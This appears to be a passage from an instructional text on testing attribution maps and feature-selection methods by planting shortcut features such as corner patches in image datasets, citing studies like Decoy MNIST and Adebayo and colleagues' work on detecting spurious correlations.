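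If the patch is perfectly reliable, the same reasoning makes the digit almost redundant, and information alone does not determine which one a network will use. In Decoy MNIST, the digits were sufficient, yet the network relied heavily on the squares. If the intervention shows that the network does not rely on the patch, the researcher can make the patch more useful by adding noise to the digits until a network without the patch is right only 80% of the time. Reducing k has a similar effect, because one patch pixel may be far more informative than any single digit pixel. A method that still misses the patch under these conditions is not sensitive to it.

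### Planted shortcuts in attribution maps

Birchfield (2026) runs a similar experiment with attribution maps in *Introduction to Computer Vision*. He trained one network to tell cats from cars in small photographs, and another on the same photographs with a white 5×5 marker in the corner of every car. The second network's accuracy was 98.0% with the markers and 63.0% without them, so it had learned to rely on the marker. He then counted how often the brightest point of each map lay on the marker's position.

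| Network | Test photographs | Plain gradient | GradCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without markers | With markers | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with markers | With markers | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with markers | Without markers | 56% | 92% |

Attribution maps did much better here than in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, where the maps also highlighted watermarks for networks that had never learned from them. Birchfield's marker was perfectly reliable in training, and he recorded only the brightest point, so a moderate highlight on the marker would not have counted. His experiment also used one network of each kind, with 300 training photographs per class, so it is more an illustration than a measurement of how well the methods work.

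Birchfield takes the high GradCAM figure on photographs without markers as a sign that GradCAM detects the shortcut more dependably than the plain gradient. The figure does reveal something about the network, but someone who saw GradCAM highlight an empty corner might dismiss it as an error.

Birchfield also knew where to look, which a user often does not. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the networks relied on them, and tested whether several kinds of explanation would reveal an artefact that the user did not know about. The explanations were ineffective, especially for artefacts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an artefact it did not use. In *Debugging Tests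 for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues found that people failed to identify defective models from attribution maps and relied mainly on the models' predictions instead.

A global mask might work better with a corner patch, because people would notice a cluster of high scores in an otherwise blank margin even if they expected nothing there. It would help less with a shortcut that has no particular location. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses coloured versions of Fashion-MNIST with three kinds of shortcut: a patch, a background and a colour cast over the image. If a colour cast indicates the class, almost any pixel can reveal it, so a mask could select ordinary pixels on the garment even though the network does not use the garment's shape.

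### How far the results transfer

A method's success at finding one kind of planted feature is weak evidence that it will find another. LassoNet did much better on XOR than on RING, while mRMR did the reverse. A bright corner patch is compact, has high contrast and is informative by itself. The strokes that separate a 4 from a 9 provide weaker evidence, spread over many pixels whose information partly overlaps. *A Performance-Driven Benchmark for Feature Selection in Tabular Deep Learning* criticises earlier benchmarks for relying on toy synthetic data, and judges selections by how well neural networks perform with them. This is more realistic, but the important features are no longer known in advance.

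One compromise is to plant features that resemble real strokes. A researcher could erase a short piece of the same stroke in most images of one class, or add a faint line at different places on the digit. Varying the feature's length and reliability would show how weak it can be before the method misses it. If the method finds all of 20 independently planted features of one kind, its success rate for that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. This figure applies only to features drawn the same way on the same sort of images.

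Planting a feature also changes the training data, and therefore the network and the mask. Like the test with shifted digits, it checks the method rather than a particular published mask, which could still come from a bad seed or contain a plotting error.

Even in the altered dataset, finding the patch is no evidence about the other selected pixels. Suppose a mask's top 50 pixels are one patch pixel and 49 border pixels that are always black. If the patch perfectly predicts the label, a new classifier trained on those 50 pixels could reach 100% accuracy. Removing the patch pixel and retraining would show that the other 49 carry no information about the label.
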